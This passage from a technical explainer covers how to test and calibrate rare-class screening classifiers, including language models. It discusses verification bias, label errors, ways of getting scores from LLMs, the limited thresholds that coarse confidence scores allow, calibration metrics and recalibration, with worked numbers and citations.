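One way to limit this noise is to keep the negatives that a model is most likely to flag. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) did this for about a million simulated bank transactions, 0.12% of which involved money laundering. It kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and 2,502 legitimate ones. The legitimate ones included all 363 that conventional machine-learning models rated most suspicious, each with a weight of one, and others that were weighted to represent about 470 transactions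 each on average. In tests on two such collections, the typical error in the estimated F1 was at most 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 when legitimate transactions were picked at random. The 95% confidence intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide, and the gain depends on the model being tested making the same sort of mistakes as the models that chose the suspicious cases.

Seven language models had F1 scores of 41% to 51% on the enriched set, where a program that flags everything gets 50%. After weighting, the language models and that program all scored about 0.25%. However, the prompts didn't say which transaction the models were supposed to judge, so the result is better evidence that weighting matters than that the models are poor at the task.

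### Checking the records that a model did not flag

Once a screening model is in use, people check the records it flags, which produces labels without extra work. These labels can be used to measure precision but not sensitivity, because every miss is among the records that nobody checked. Medical statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates verification bias with an imaginary cancer scan of 500 patients. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsy results are typical of each group, there are about 67 cancers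 among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans, so the sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction is simple, but it needs checked cases from the unflagged group and assumes they are typical of that group. Patients whose doctors order a biopsy despite a normal scan may not be typical of all patients with normal scans. Checking a random sample of unflagged records avoids this problem.

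In a recent example from Farahat's *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Its false positive rate was below 1%, so a check of the flagged postings would have found few errors, yet it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It caught those that mentioned remote work at the top of a short posting and tended to miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. The long postings were for better-paid jobs, so a standard analysis of these labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

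A small sample of unflagged records is often not enough. In the running example, the 94,150 unflagged records include 100 misses. Suppose testers have checked every flag and found the 900 true positives, and then label 1,000 random unflagged records.

| Misses found in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 91% |
| 2 | 20% | 83% |
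| 3 or more | 9% | 76% or less |

The true sensitivity is 90%. If testers check 1,000 unflagged records and find no misses, the rule of three still allows for about 280 misses in the whole unflagged pile, which would mean a sensitivity of 76%. To support a sensitivity of 95% with 900 true flags, they would need to check almost 6,000 unflagged records without finding a miss, about as many as in the random sample at the start. Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published research. A study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

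Testers learn more from each label if they sample most heavily where misses are likely and weight the results to correct for it. If the model gives scores, the records just below the threshold are the obvious place to start. Marchant and Rubinstein also update the sampling plan after each batch of labels, and their method matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven test cases. A second model can also help find suspicious cases. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks medical claims. A stronger model rechecked 300 claims that the system had accepted and disagreed with 11. A clinical expert then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the rest, without seeing any model's verdict. Testers still need to sample the records that look safe. Farahat found that most of the remaining uncertainty came from the largest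 group of unflagged postings, where one label could represent 300 records.

### Errors in the reference labels

The calculations so far assume that the reference labels, which serve as the truth in a test, are correct. But people usually provide these labels, and they miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have observed it in radiology and airport baggage screening. It is a particular concern when people label a sample of unflagged records, because in the running example only about one record in 1,000 would be positive.

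*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate further, because adding voters makes a majority worse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

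They then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. Participants also labelled images with known answers, mixed in with the rest, and learned after each one whether they had been right. In some groups 20% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, and in others 50% did. Some groups answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

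When 20% of the feedback examples were positive, individual participants missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. Balanced feedback lowered the miss rate and raised the false alarm rate, although the images to be labelled were the same. Asking for probabilities also helped once Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's answers. In the groups whose feedback was 20% positive, the pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and the pooled probabilities missed far fewer.

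With 20% feedback, using the images with known answers to correct the probabilities gave the lowest miss rate. Correcting each participant separately made the pooled labels worse, and they missed about 55% of the cancerous cells. A further correction to the pooled probabilities cut the misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases, one at the real prevalence to measure labellers' performance and another with more positives to train them. Their evidence comes from one image task at 20% prevalence, so it is uncertain how well the remedies work at 1%.

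Labellers also mark negatives as positive, and at low prevalence even a tiny rate of this error can make many of the labelled positives wrong. Suppose labellers label every positive in the running example correctly but wrongly mark 0.5% of the negatives as positive. That adds 495 false positives to the 1,000 real ones, so a third of the labelled positives are wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the general rule that, for rare categories, the relative error in the number of positives is roughly the labeller's false positive rate divided by the prevalence, which is 50% here.

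A perfect model would appear to find only 1,000 of the 1,495 labelled positives, a sensitivity of 67%. The running example's measured sensitivity would be 62% instead of 90% if the model flagged the mislabelled negatives as rarely as other negatives. But mislabelled negatives are often borderline, so the model may well flag more of them. If it flagged all 495, its measured sensitivity would be 93%. Its measured specificity would stay above 95% in either case.

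These errors also invalidate the test that 59 positives were supposed to make possible. A random sample of 6,000 records contains about 60 real positives and, at this error rate, about 30 negatives mislabelled as positive, which even a perfect model would appear to miss. The mislabelled records are all among the 90 or so labelled positive, so a second, more careful person can find them by rechecking those 90 in a few hours. Rechecking only the records where the model and the label disagree would take less time when the model is good, but it favours the model, because it leaves in place every mistake that both of them made.

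## Where does a language model's score come from, and how finely can it be cut?

A team can compare thresholds on a sound test set only if the model gives each record a score. Many language models used for screening return only yes or no. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* that a team then has no threshold to lower when positives are rare or misses are serious.

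Rewording the prompt is a poor substitute for adjusting a threshold. Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025) tried it in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs* with two models and two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and whether studies support scientific claims. Adding a warning that a wrong "yes" was worse than a wrong "no" changed GPT-4o mini's precision by a point or less and lowered the precision of a small Llama model. The opposite warning raised recall on the grammar task but did not change it on the claims task.

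### Stated confidence

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model for its answer and a confidence, often from 0 to 100, in a single call. This works with any model that generates text.

Yang and colleagues asked for the probability that a student would screen positive, which is already a score. Many prompts ask instead how confident the model is in the answer it gave. That number needs converting, because a confidence of 0.95 in a "no" means a score of 0.05 for being positive. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) write the rule, with c for the stated confidence and s for the score, as

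s = c if the answer is "yes"

s = 1 − c if the answer is "no"

The conversion gives a hesitant "yes" (0.55) and a hesitant "no" (0.45) similar scores, and puts a confident "yes" and a confident "no" at opposite ends of the scale. A team that skips it and flags every record with a confidence of at least 0.9 would also flag the confident "no" answers. In the running example, the model answers "no" to 94,150 of the 100,000 records. If it is confident about most of them, as it should be when nearly all are negative, the team would flag most of the collection.

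Sun and colleagues think language models have a reputation for unreliable confidence partly because researchers skipped this step. The rule produces an odd result when a model is less than 0.5 confident in its own answer, since a "yes" at 0.3 becomes a score of 0.3. This happened in fewer than 3% of their cases.

Models also reuse the same few confidence values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B label 872 film review sentences as positive or negative. It used eight different confidence values, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. It never used more than 12 values on any of four datasets, the largest of which had 8,604 examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly, and letting the models reason first didn't fix the problem.

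When Sun and colleagues asked for scores to three decimal places, the extra digits were noise, and the ranking got worse in all six combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o mini on a set of biomedical questions, AUPRC fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Before each token it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt demands a one-word answer, a program can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at that position and compute

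s = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

This takes one call and uses information that the written answer leaves out. Proboszcz and Cichosz recommend it after comparing it with plain labels and stated scores on 15 sets of biomedical papers, in which few papers were relevant. Their best setups had an average AUPRC above 0.4 without examples in the prompt and nearly 0.5 with them. A random forest trained on labelled papers reached 0.5, or 0.55 after tuning.

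Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" can hide a model's doubt. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" 0.02, and spreads the other 0.92 over words such as "possibly" and "unclear". The score is 0.75, the same as for a record where "yes" had 0.75 and "no" had 0.25. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) call the discarded probability *The Silent Vote*. Their remedy takes the 50 most probable tokens and credits each one to the labels it closely resembles in the model's internal representation. On toxic comments, this raised AUROC from 0.784 to 0.882 for one small model and from 0.812 to 0.835 for another, and made the scores less overconfident. They haven't tried it on large models.

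The same information can refine a stated confidence. When a model writes "95", it chose the 9 and the 5 from ten possible digits each, and each digit had a probability. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the digits instead of taking the written ones:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where both sums run over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit was 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The written answer is 95, but the average is 87 + 4 = 91. The formula is an approximation, since the probabilities for the second digit depend on the first digit that the model actually wrote. Even so, it turned 8 to 12 distinct values per dataset into 630 to 2,227, without an extra call.

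The obstacle is access. Seven of the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested don't expose token probabilities, and neither do most commercial services.

### Scoring the answer that the model gave

Researchers often compare a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities to see which deserves more trust. For a fair comparison, Kim and Kang (2026) require in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that both numbers, and the label that records whether the answer was right, refer to the same answer. Suppose a model answers "Lyon" with a stated confidence of 0.8 when the correct answer is "Paris". A researcher who reads the token probability of "Paris" will get a low number, but the gap doesn't show which method is better because the two figures refer to different answers.

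This mistake has a large effect. Kim and Kang gave five open models short questions from four datasets. When they kept the same prompt but scored the reference answer instead of the model's own, the average token score fell by 0.458. In a screening task, the equivalent mistake is to compare the probability of the "yes" token with the model's stated confidence in its "no".

Even for a fixed answer, the token score depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang measured the probability of each answer twice, once after the bare question and once in the prompt that had produced it. The average score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. The order of the answers also changed, which matters more for screening, and AUROC (here the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one) rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, higher than the token score's in the first measurement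 but lower than in the second. A threshold therefore applies only to the prompt in which the team set it.

### Repeated calls, several prompts and tournaments

A team that can't see token probabilities can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's replies, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. This is usually called consistency sampling. Four calls give only five possible scores: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The "yes" answers can also come from several models. Sanghera and colleagues paired models and included a paper either if at least one model selected it or only if both did. These two rules are the two useful thresholds on the number of "yes" votes from two models.

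Consistency sampling can look much better than it is, depending on how its accuracy is averaged. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as a model rejects its least confident answers, and averaged it over all rejection rates. Consistency sampling ranked first of five methods, with 0.808, when they joined the measured points with straight lines, but last, with 0.683, when they drew steps, which count only thresholds that exist. The curve ends by convention at 100% accuracy when the model rejects everything, so for a coarse score, a straight line to that point adds accuracy that no threshold delivers.

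Averaging the stated confidences from four calls did better, at 0.734, but cost 6.8 times as much as asking for the label alone. Digit probabilities reached 0.736 at 1.7 times the label-only cost.

A team can also vary the question, by asking ten paraphrases of it or ten narrower questions, such as whether a paper reports a randomised trial or whether the patients are adults. Averaging the answers treats every "yes" as evidence for a positive, which it may not be. On one of the datasets that Sun and colleagues used, the positive cases were pairs of sentences in which the second doesn't follow from the first, so a "yes" to "do the sentences share many words?" suggested a negative. Averaging ten such answers gave a mean AUPRC of 0.462, which is worse than random scores on that dataset. Logistic regression, which learns a weight and a sign for each question from labelled examples, raised it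 to 0.912.

Tournaments avoid asking for a number at all. Yoon and colleagues show the model two records and ask which is more likely to be positive. Each record has an Elo rating, as chess players do, and after a comparison the rating of record A changes by

32 × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)). Between two records with equal ratings the winner gains 16 points, but a winner that was already 400 points ahead gains only about 3. After enough rounds the ratings rank the whole collection. GPT-4o mini reached an AUROC of 0.928 on the grammar task and 0.883 on the scientific claims. Its best F1 was also higher than with plain yes-or-no answers, at 0.910 against 0.895 and 0.753 against 0.701. However, Yoon and colleagues picked the best round and the best threshold on the same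 data that they used to measure F1, which flatters the method.

The ratings stopped improving after 10 to 20 rounds, and each round takes about as much computation as classifying every record once. For 100,000 records, ten rounds means 500,000 comparisons, and at 1% prevalence 98% of random pairs would contain two negatives. In the two test sets, about 69% and 26% of the cases were positive, judging from the published rates, so the experiments don't show how many rounds a rare class needs. Running the tournament on only the 5,850 flagged records would reduce ten rounds to 29,250 comparisons, and about a quarter of the pairs would match a positive against a negative. This would improve the order in which people read the flags, but it couldn't recover the 100 positives that were not flagged.

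### Typed decision models

A typed decision model takes a document, a question and a list of allowed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. TypeSafe AI announced the first commercial one, Jev, on 15 September 2026, according to AI Engineer's conference page *Jev CEO* (2026). Open models soon followed, among them Laya and *Beveridge* (2026). They typically accept yes-or-no questions, choices among options, and questions answered with a level on an ordered scale. Beveridge allows up to 300 options per choice.

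Brom and Li (2026) explain in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* how this differs from reading token probabilities. For an ordinary language model, the probability of the answer "not relevant" is the probability of "not" multiplied by the probability of "relevant" after "not". The probabilities of all the allowed answers add up to 1 at most, and the rest belongs to other text. A typed model instead computes one number, z, for each option and converts these numbers into probabilities that always add up to 1:

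p(option j) = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_l / T)

The sum runs over all the options, and T is a constant that controls how extreme the probabilities are. Laya computes each option's z by placing a marker in front of each option, processing the question, options and document together, and converting its internal representation of each marker into a score. The probabilities add up to 1 even when no option fits, so a caller who expects such cases needs to supply an option for them.

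"Confidence" has three meanings in these systems. It can mean the highest probability, c. Jev reports (k × c − 1) / (k − 1) for k options, which is 2c − 1 for a yes-or-no question. Laya reports one minus the entropy divided by its maximum, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. If "yes" has a probability of 0.05, these three confidences are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.71, and all are confidence in "no". For screening, the number to compare with a threshold is the probability of "yes", 0.05.

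In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed the first 28 papers on these systems, all posted within nine days of Jev's release. They found no evidence that the typed format itself makes decisions more accurate than reading label tokens from a comparable language model. In one of those papers, Yu and Yao trained both kinds of output on the same model and data to answer questions about images, and both averaged 76.1% accuracy.

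In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to answer up to 27 questions about each of 195,857 Texas police reports on road crashes. The gains were in speed and cost. The work cost $0.154 per thousand reports, so the running example's 100,000 records would cost about $15 at that rate.

Typed models still depend on wording. In *TypedBench* (2026), restating the same rule changed the strongest model's accuracy by 24 points. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which swapping the names "yes" and "no" between two written definitions cut Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581. Every answer was still in the right format, so checking only the format would not have revealed the problem.

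### How many thresholds does a score allow?

Suppose the model in the running example states a confidence, and its scores take only four values after conversion. It gives 0.95 to 600 positives and 990 negatives, 0.85 to 300 positives and 3,960 negatives, 0.15 to 70 positives and 14,850 negatives, and 0.05 to 30 positives and 79,200 negatives. A threshold flags either all records with the same score or none of them, so the team has four thresholds to choose from.

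| Threshold | Records flagged | Positives found | Positive predictive value | Reading time at 89 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,590 | 600 | 37.7% | 39 hours |
| 0.85 | 5,850 | 900 | 15.4% | 145 hours |
| 0.15 | 20,770 | 970 | 4.7% | 513 hours |
| 0.05 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 2,472 hours |

A threshold of 0.9 gives the same flags as 0.95, and 0.5 gives the same flags as 0.85. If the team has time to read 3,000 records, no threshold flags exactly that many. It can read the top 1,590 and then pick 1,410 at random from the 4,260 records tied at 0.85, which would add about 99 positives. Finding 95% of positives requires 20,770 flags, more than three times as many as finding 90%. No threshold makes even half of the flags correct.

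Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same problem on the film reviews. Rejecting 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers by stated confidence left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and raised accuracy to 98.7%, so reaching 98% meant rejecting another 16% of the answers. With the digit probabilities, rejecting 28.1% was enough.

Sun and colleagues measured this effect across nine models and three English datasets: general yes-or-no questions, biomedical yes-or-no questions, and pairs of sentences to compare. Two models gave too many unreadable replies on one dataset, which left 25 combinations of model and dataset. The study compared seven ways of building a score, and those that combined several answers used ten calls per case. It held back 30% of each dataset, about 300 cases, for testing.

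In their setup, the model decides the cases where it is confident of a yes or a no, and people decide the rest. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 therefore count as the same level of confidence. A screening team that flags only high scores could have up to twice as many thresholds as the numbers below. For example, GPT-4o mini gave four distinct scores on the sentence pairs, which count as two levels of confidence.

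Sun and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked the cases well, averaging 0.80 on a rescaled AUPRC where random scores get 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. But it had only 1 to 13 levels, with a median of 6, and in the median combination 58% of cases shared a single level. When the researchers asked ten narrower questions, weighted the answers by logistic regression and calibrated the result, the median rose to 228 levels and the maximum to 282, nearly one per test case. The largest tie shrank to 3% of cases. Adding random noise to stated confidences broke ties but gave no benefit in 17 of 18 combinations.

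Finer scores didn't usually rank better. Compared with stated confidence, the weighted narrow questions improved AUPRC in 4 of the 25 combinations and the weighted paraphrases in 9. The gains went mainly to weak models. Llama 3.1 8B, which was 66% accurate on the sentence pairs, improved from 0.799 to 0.952 with paraphrases. Models above about 90% accuracy lost 0.048 on average. On the biomedical questions, GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.953 to 0.667 with narrow questions but scored 0.960 with paraphrases. Sun and colleagues suggest combining answers for models below about 85% accuracy. For models above about 90%, they suggest keeping the stated confidence unless the team needs finer thresholds.

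That advice comes from datasets in which 62% to 66% of cases were positive, so it may not hold for rare classes, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. At 1% prevalence, the levels that matter are those among the few thousand highest-scoring records, but Sun and colleagues counted levels across the whole test set. They also needed at least 155 labelled examples to fit the weights, and a random sample of 155 records from the running example would contain one or two positives. A team would have to enrich the sample with positives and then correct for the enrichment.

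Token probabilities have many distinct values, but most are close to 0 or 1. For the two models in the study that expose them, between 65% and 94% of cases had a confidence above 0.99, which is called saturation. Rounding to two decimals removes the differences between such scores, so 0.999 and 0.9999 both become 1.00. Temperature scaling spreads out the unrounded scores by dividing the log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" over the probability of "no") by a constant, which keeps the cases in the same order. With a constant of 4, 0.999 becomes 0.85 and 0.9999 becomes 0.91.

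With a fixed set of 200 thresholds, this raised the share of cases that GPT-4o mini could decide with at most 5% errors from 0–5% to 63–75%. A team that keeps the exact probabilities can get the same result by setting its threshold at, say, 0.9993. So it makes sense to store token probabilities unrounded, especially for a rare class, where most scores will be very close to zero.

Jev rounds its probabilities before returning them. According to Tang and Zheng, they come in steps of 0.01, from 0.01 to 1.00, and one study found no zero in 2.4 million answers. A hundred values are enough for most purposes, but Rafe and Das found that the lowest one was higher than the actual frequency of several events in their crash reports. At 0.1% prevalence, the scores of 100,000 records would add up to at least 1,000, although only 100 records are positive. Recalibration can lower the scores, but it can't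 separate records that share one. If some of the 100 positives score 0.01, a team would have to read every record with that score to be sure of finding them.

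## Are the scores calibrated for the rare class?

When a model gives a record a score of 0.95, most people will read it as a 95% chance that the record is positive. That reading is right only if the scores are calibrated for the positive class, which means that among records with a score of s, a share s are truly positive:

P(positive | score = s) = s

The four scores in the running example fail this test badly.

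| Score | Records | Positives | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,590 | 600 | 37.7% |
| 0.85 | 4,260 | 300 | 7.0% |
| 0.15 | 14,920 | 70 | 0.47% |
| 0.05 | 79,230 | 30 | 0.04% |

Every score is too high. Added together, they predict about 11,300 positives, and there are only 1,000.

Yet the same scores rank the records well, with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged. The scores would then predict about 1,130 positives, which is nearly right, but they would still be miscalibrated at individual scores, because the top group would have a score of 0.095 when 38% of its records are positive.

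### Confidence in the chosen answer

Much of the research on language models measures top-label calibration rather than calibration for the rare class. Top-label calibration is how closely the model's confidence in the answer it chose matches how often that answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) define calibration this way in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They found no calibration results of any kind in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

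A model can do well on top-label calibration and still give misleading scores for the rare class. In the running example, a "yes" with a score of 0.95 and a "no" with a score of 0.05 both count as 95% confidence. Together they cover 80,820 records, and 98.7% of those answers are right. At 85% confidence, 79.0% are right. Overall, the model's average confidence is 93.1% and its accuracy is 95.0%, so it looks well calibrated, if slightly underconfident. But when it answers "yes" with 95% confidence, it is right only 37.7% of the time. These errors barely lower the accuracy of the 95% confidence group because the group also contains 79,200 easy negatives.

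### How to measure calibration

A reliability diagram shows how well scores are calibrated. Testers sort the records into bins by score and plot the share of positives in each bin against the bin's average score. Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high. All four points in the running example lie below the diagonal.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between the two quantities, weighted by the number of records in each bin:

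ECE = Σ (records in bin / all records) × |average score − share positive|

In the running example, ECE is 0.103 for the positive class and 0.042 for top-label confidence. A paper that reports an ECE without saying which kind leaves out important information.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). It is 0.044 here. Unlike ECE, it depends on discrimination as well as calibration. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected value only by giving the true probabilities.

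Medical statisticians often use two other numbers, which van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, obtain by fitting logistic regressions to the test results. Both work with log-odds. The calibration intercept is the a in

log-odds of a positive = a + log-odds of the score

It is zero if the scores have the right overall level and negative if they are too high. The calibration slope is the b in

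log-odds of a positive = a′ + b × log-odds of the score

The calibration slope is below 1 if the scores are too close to 0 or 1, and above 1 if they are not close enough. The running example has an intercept of about −3.9, so the odds that its scores imply are about 50 times too high. Its slope is about 1.2. Nearly all of the problem is therefore in the overall level, which is easier to correct than the slope.

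### Why a low error proves little

Suppose a program gives every record a score of 0.01. At 1% prevalence it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores don't separate positives from negatives. Its Brier score is 0.0099, less than a quarter of the 0.044 for the model in the running example, even though that model finds 90% of the positives.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a constant score can push ECE towards zero, and they recommend the Brier score as a proper alternative. At low prevalence, however, the Brier score also needs a baseline. Replacing the running example's four scores with the true shares in the table would give a Brier score of 0.0075, which is 24% better than the constant score's, but both are close to zero. At 1% prevalence, a Brier score of 0.02 is twice as bad as the constant score's, though most readers would think it excellent.

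ECE also gives little weight to the records a screening team cares about. Suppose a team corrected three of the four scores and left the 1,590 top records at 0.95. The team would read these records first, and a score of 0.95 overstates their chance of being positive by 57 percentage points. ECE would be only 0.009, because the group holds 1.6% of the records. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls ECE "the most criticised metric" and adds that it depends on the choice of bins.

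Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, encountered this problem with language models that screen MRI reports for spinal narrowing. About 95% of their labels were negative. They first considered adaptive calibration error, which uses bins with equal numbers of records. This avoids nearly empty bins, but when positives are rare, most bins contain almost only negatives. In the example with the uncorrected top group, ten equal bins again give an error of 0.009.

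Their own measure, imbalanced ECE, keeps the ordinary bins and changes the weight of each one to

(1 − γ) × (records in bin / all records) + γ / (number of bins)

With γ at 0 this is ordinary ECE, and with γ at 1 every bin counts equally. Strong and colleagues used ten bins and set γ to 0.3, so even a nearly empty bin gets a weight of at least 3%. In the example, this weighting raises the error from 0.009 to 0.024. In their own test, the best-calibrated scores had an ECE of 0.01 and an imbalanced ECE of 0.08.

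Imbalanced ECE makes errors among high scores more visible, but it still gives a constant score of 0.01 a perfect zero. Strong and colleagues chose γ by judgement, and results with different values aren't comparable. The extra weight also goes to the bins with the fewest records, where the observed share of positives is least reliable. Their test set had 540 cases, of which perhaps 27 were positive, so a few labels could change the result considerably.

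Class-wise ECE, as *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) defines it, averages the calibration error over both classes. For a yes-or-no question, this average equals the positive-class ECE, because a score that overstates the chance of a positive by ten points understates the chance of a negative by the same amount. Class-wise ECE is better than top-label ECE, but negatives still dominate it.

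Other researchers report calibration error separately for positive and negative cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) found much larger errors for positives. Giving positives more weight during training reduced their error but increased the error for negatives. These errors are hard to interpret if cases are split by their true label, because even perfect probabilities look too low among the positives. A positive from a group where 7% are positive should get a score of 0.07, which gives a squared error of 0.86. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues criticise an earlier study for this reason. It treated lower Brier scores among positives after balancing the training data as an improvement, when the predicted probabilities had only moved closer to 1.

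A screening team can check calibration most directly by comparing the average score of the flagged records with their positive predictive value. In the running example, the average score is 0.88 and the positive predictive value is 15.4%.

### Language models that screen abstracts

The most detailed evidence on screening comes from Godhwani and Benrimoh's *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025). OLIVER is an open-source program that asks a language model to include or exclude a paper and to state a confidence between 0 and 1. They tested it on two finished reviews. The larger had 7,741 abstracts, of which human reviewers had included 71 (0.9%).

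They also tested pairs of models, in which an actor screens an abstract and a critic sees the actor's decision and confidence before giving its own. The pair's confidence is the average of the two models' confidences. The table shows some of the results for the larger review, with the constant score added for comparison.

| System | Relevant papers found | False flags | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
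| GPT-5 | 37 of 71 | 188 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 of 71 | 642 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 Fast, prompt favouring inclusion | 60 of 71 | 1,896 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano, either includes | 31 of 71 | 396 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano, both include | 22 of 71 | 80 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Score of 0.009 for every abstract | none | 0 | 0.009 | 0 |

GPT-5 classified 97% of the abstracts correctly, but its confidence was poorly calibrated. Pairing the models reduced the Brier score roughly tenfold and raised AUROC from 0.53–0.79 to 0.80–0.84. Godhwani and Benrimoh conclude that a critic makes the confidence more reliable and that nobody should rely on a single model's confidence.

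The gain is less impressive than it looks because the pair with the lowest Brier score missed 49 of the 71 papers, and every pair did worse than the constant score if the numbers are read as probabilities of inclusion. Pairing didn't reliably find more papers either. GPT-5 mini found 57 papers on its own, but only 39 with Grok 4 Fast as its critic, under a rule that includes a paper if either model does. The pair would have found at least 57 if GPT-5 mini had given the same answers both times, so the results must vary between runs or between set-ups.

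The figures for single models also look odd. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, yet its Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating a confidence of 0.5. In the smaller review, with 821 abstracts, GPT-5 mini found all 63 relevant papers and correctly rejected 79% of the others. If every paper it included had a higher score than every paper it rejected, its AUROC would be at least 0.79, but the published figure is 0.76. The most likely explanation is that the analysis used stated confidence without converting it to a probability of relevance, so a confident "exclude" counted as a high score. In that case, some of the miscalibration comes from the analysis and not from the models, and part of the improvement from pairing may come from computing the score differently.

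Even so, Godhwani and Benrimoh sensibly suggest that a person screen every abstract and a pair of models act as the second screener, with the person's "include" taking priority.

### Recalibrating the scores

A team with labelled records can learn a curve that turns raw scores into calibrated ones. The three common methods differ in how flexible the curve is.

Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by one positive constant, so it keeps the scores in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged. It therefore cannot lower a score of 0.95 to 0.38. The method suits a model that is overconfident in both directions, but not one that overestimates the probability of a rare class.

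Platt scaling fits two constants, usually by logistic regression:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The constant a shifts all the scores up or down, which is usually the correction needed for a rare class. If b is positive, the scores stay in the same order, so AUROC and AUPRC don't change. In the running example, the best fit is a of about −4.2 and b of about 1.2.

| Original score | After Platt scaling | True share positive |
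|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.377 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.070 |
| 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.0047 |
| 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

The new scores are far better, though the curve is too simple to match all four groups.

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. With enough labels, it would recover the true shares in the table exactly. It can't reverse the order of two records, but it can give them the same score, which changes AUROC slightly and leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

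Isotonic regression's flexibility becomes a weakness when positives are scarce. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 records contains about ten positives. Isotonic regression gives a score of exactly zero to every record that ranks below the lowest-scoring of these, and ten positives are too few to justify that. If the top few records in the sample happen to be positive, it gives a score of 1 to every record that ranks as high. Platt scaling avoids these extremes, but with ten positives the overall level of the scores is still uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. With 100 positives the uncertainty falls to about 25%, but finding that many takes 10,000 random labels, or almost 250 hours of reading at 89 seconds each.

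An enriched sample takes less labelling, but it needs the same weights as an enriched test set, or the calibration curve will reflect the sample's prevalence. The team also needs separate records to check the curve, because a curve generally fits the labels used to produce it better than new ones.

### Why rebalancing the training data distorts probabilities

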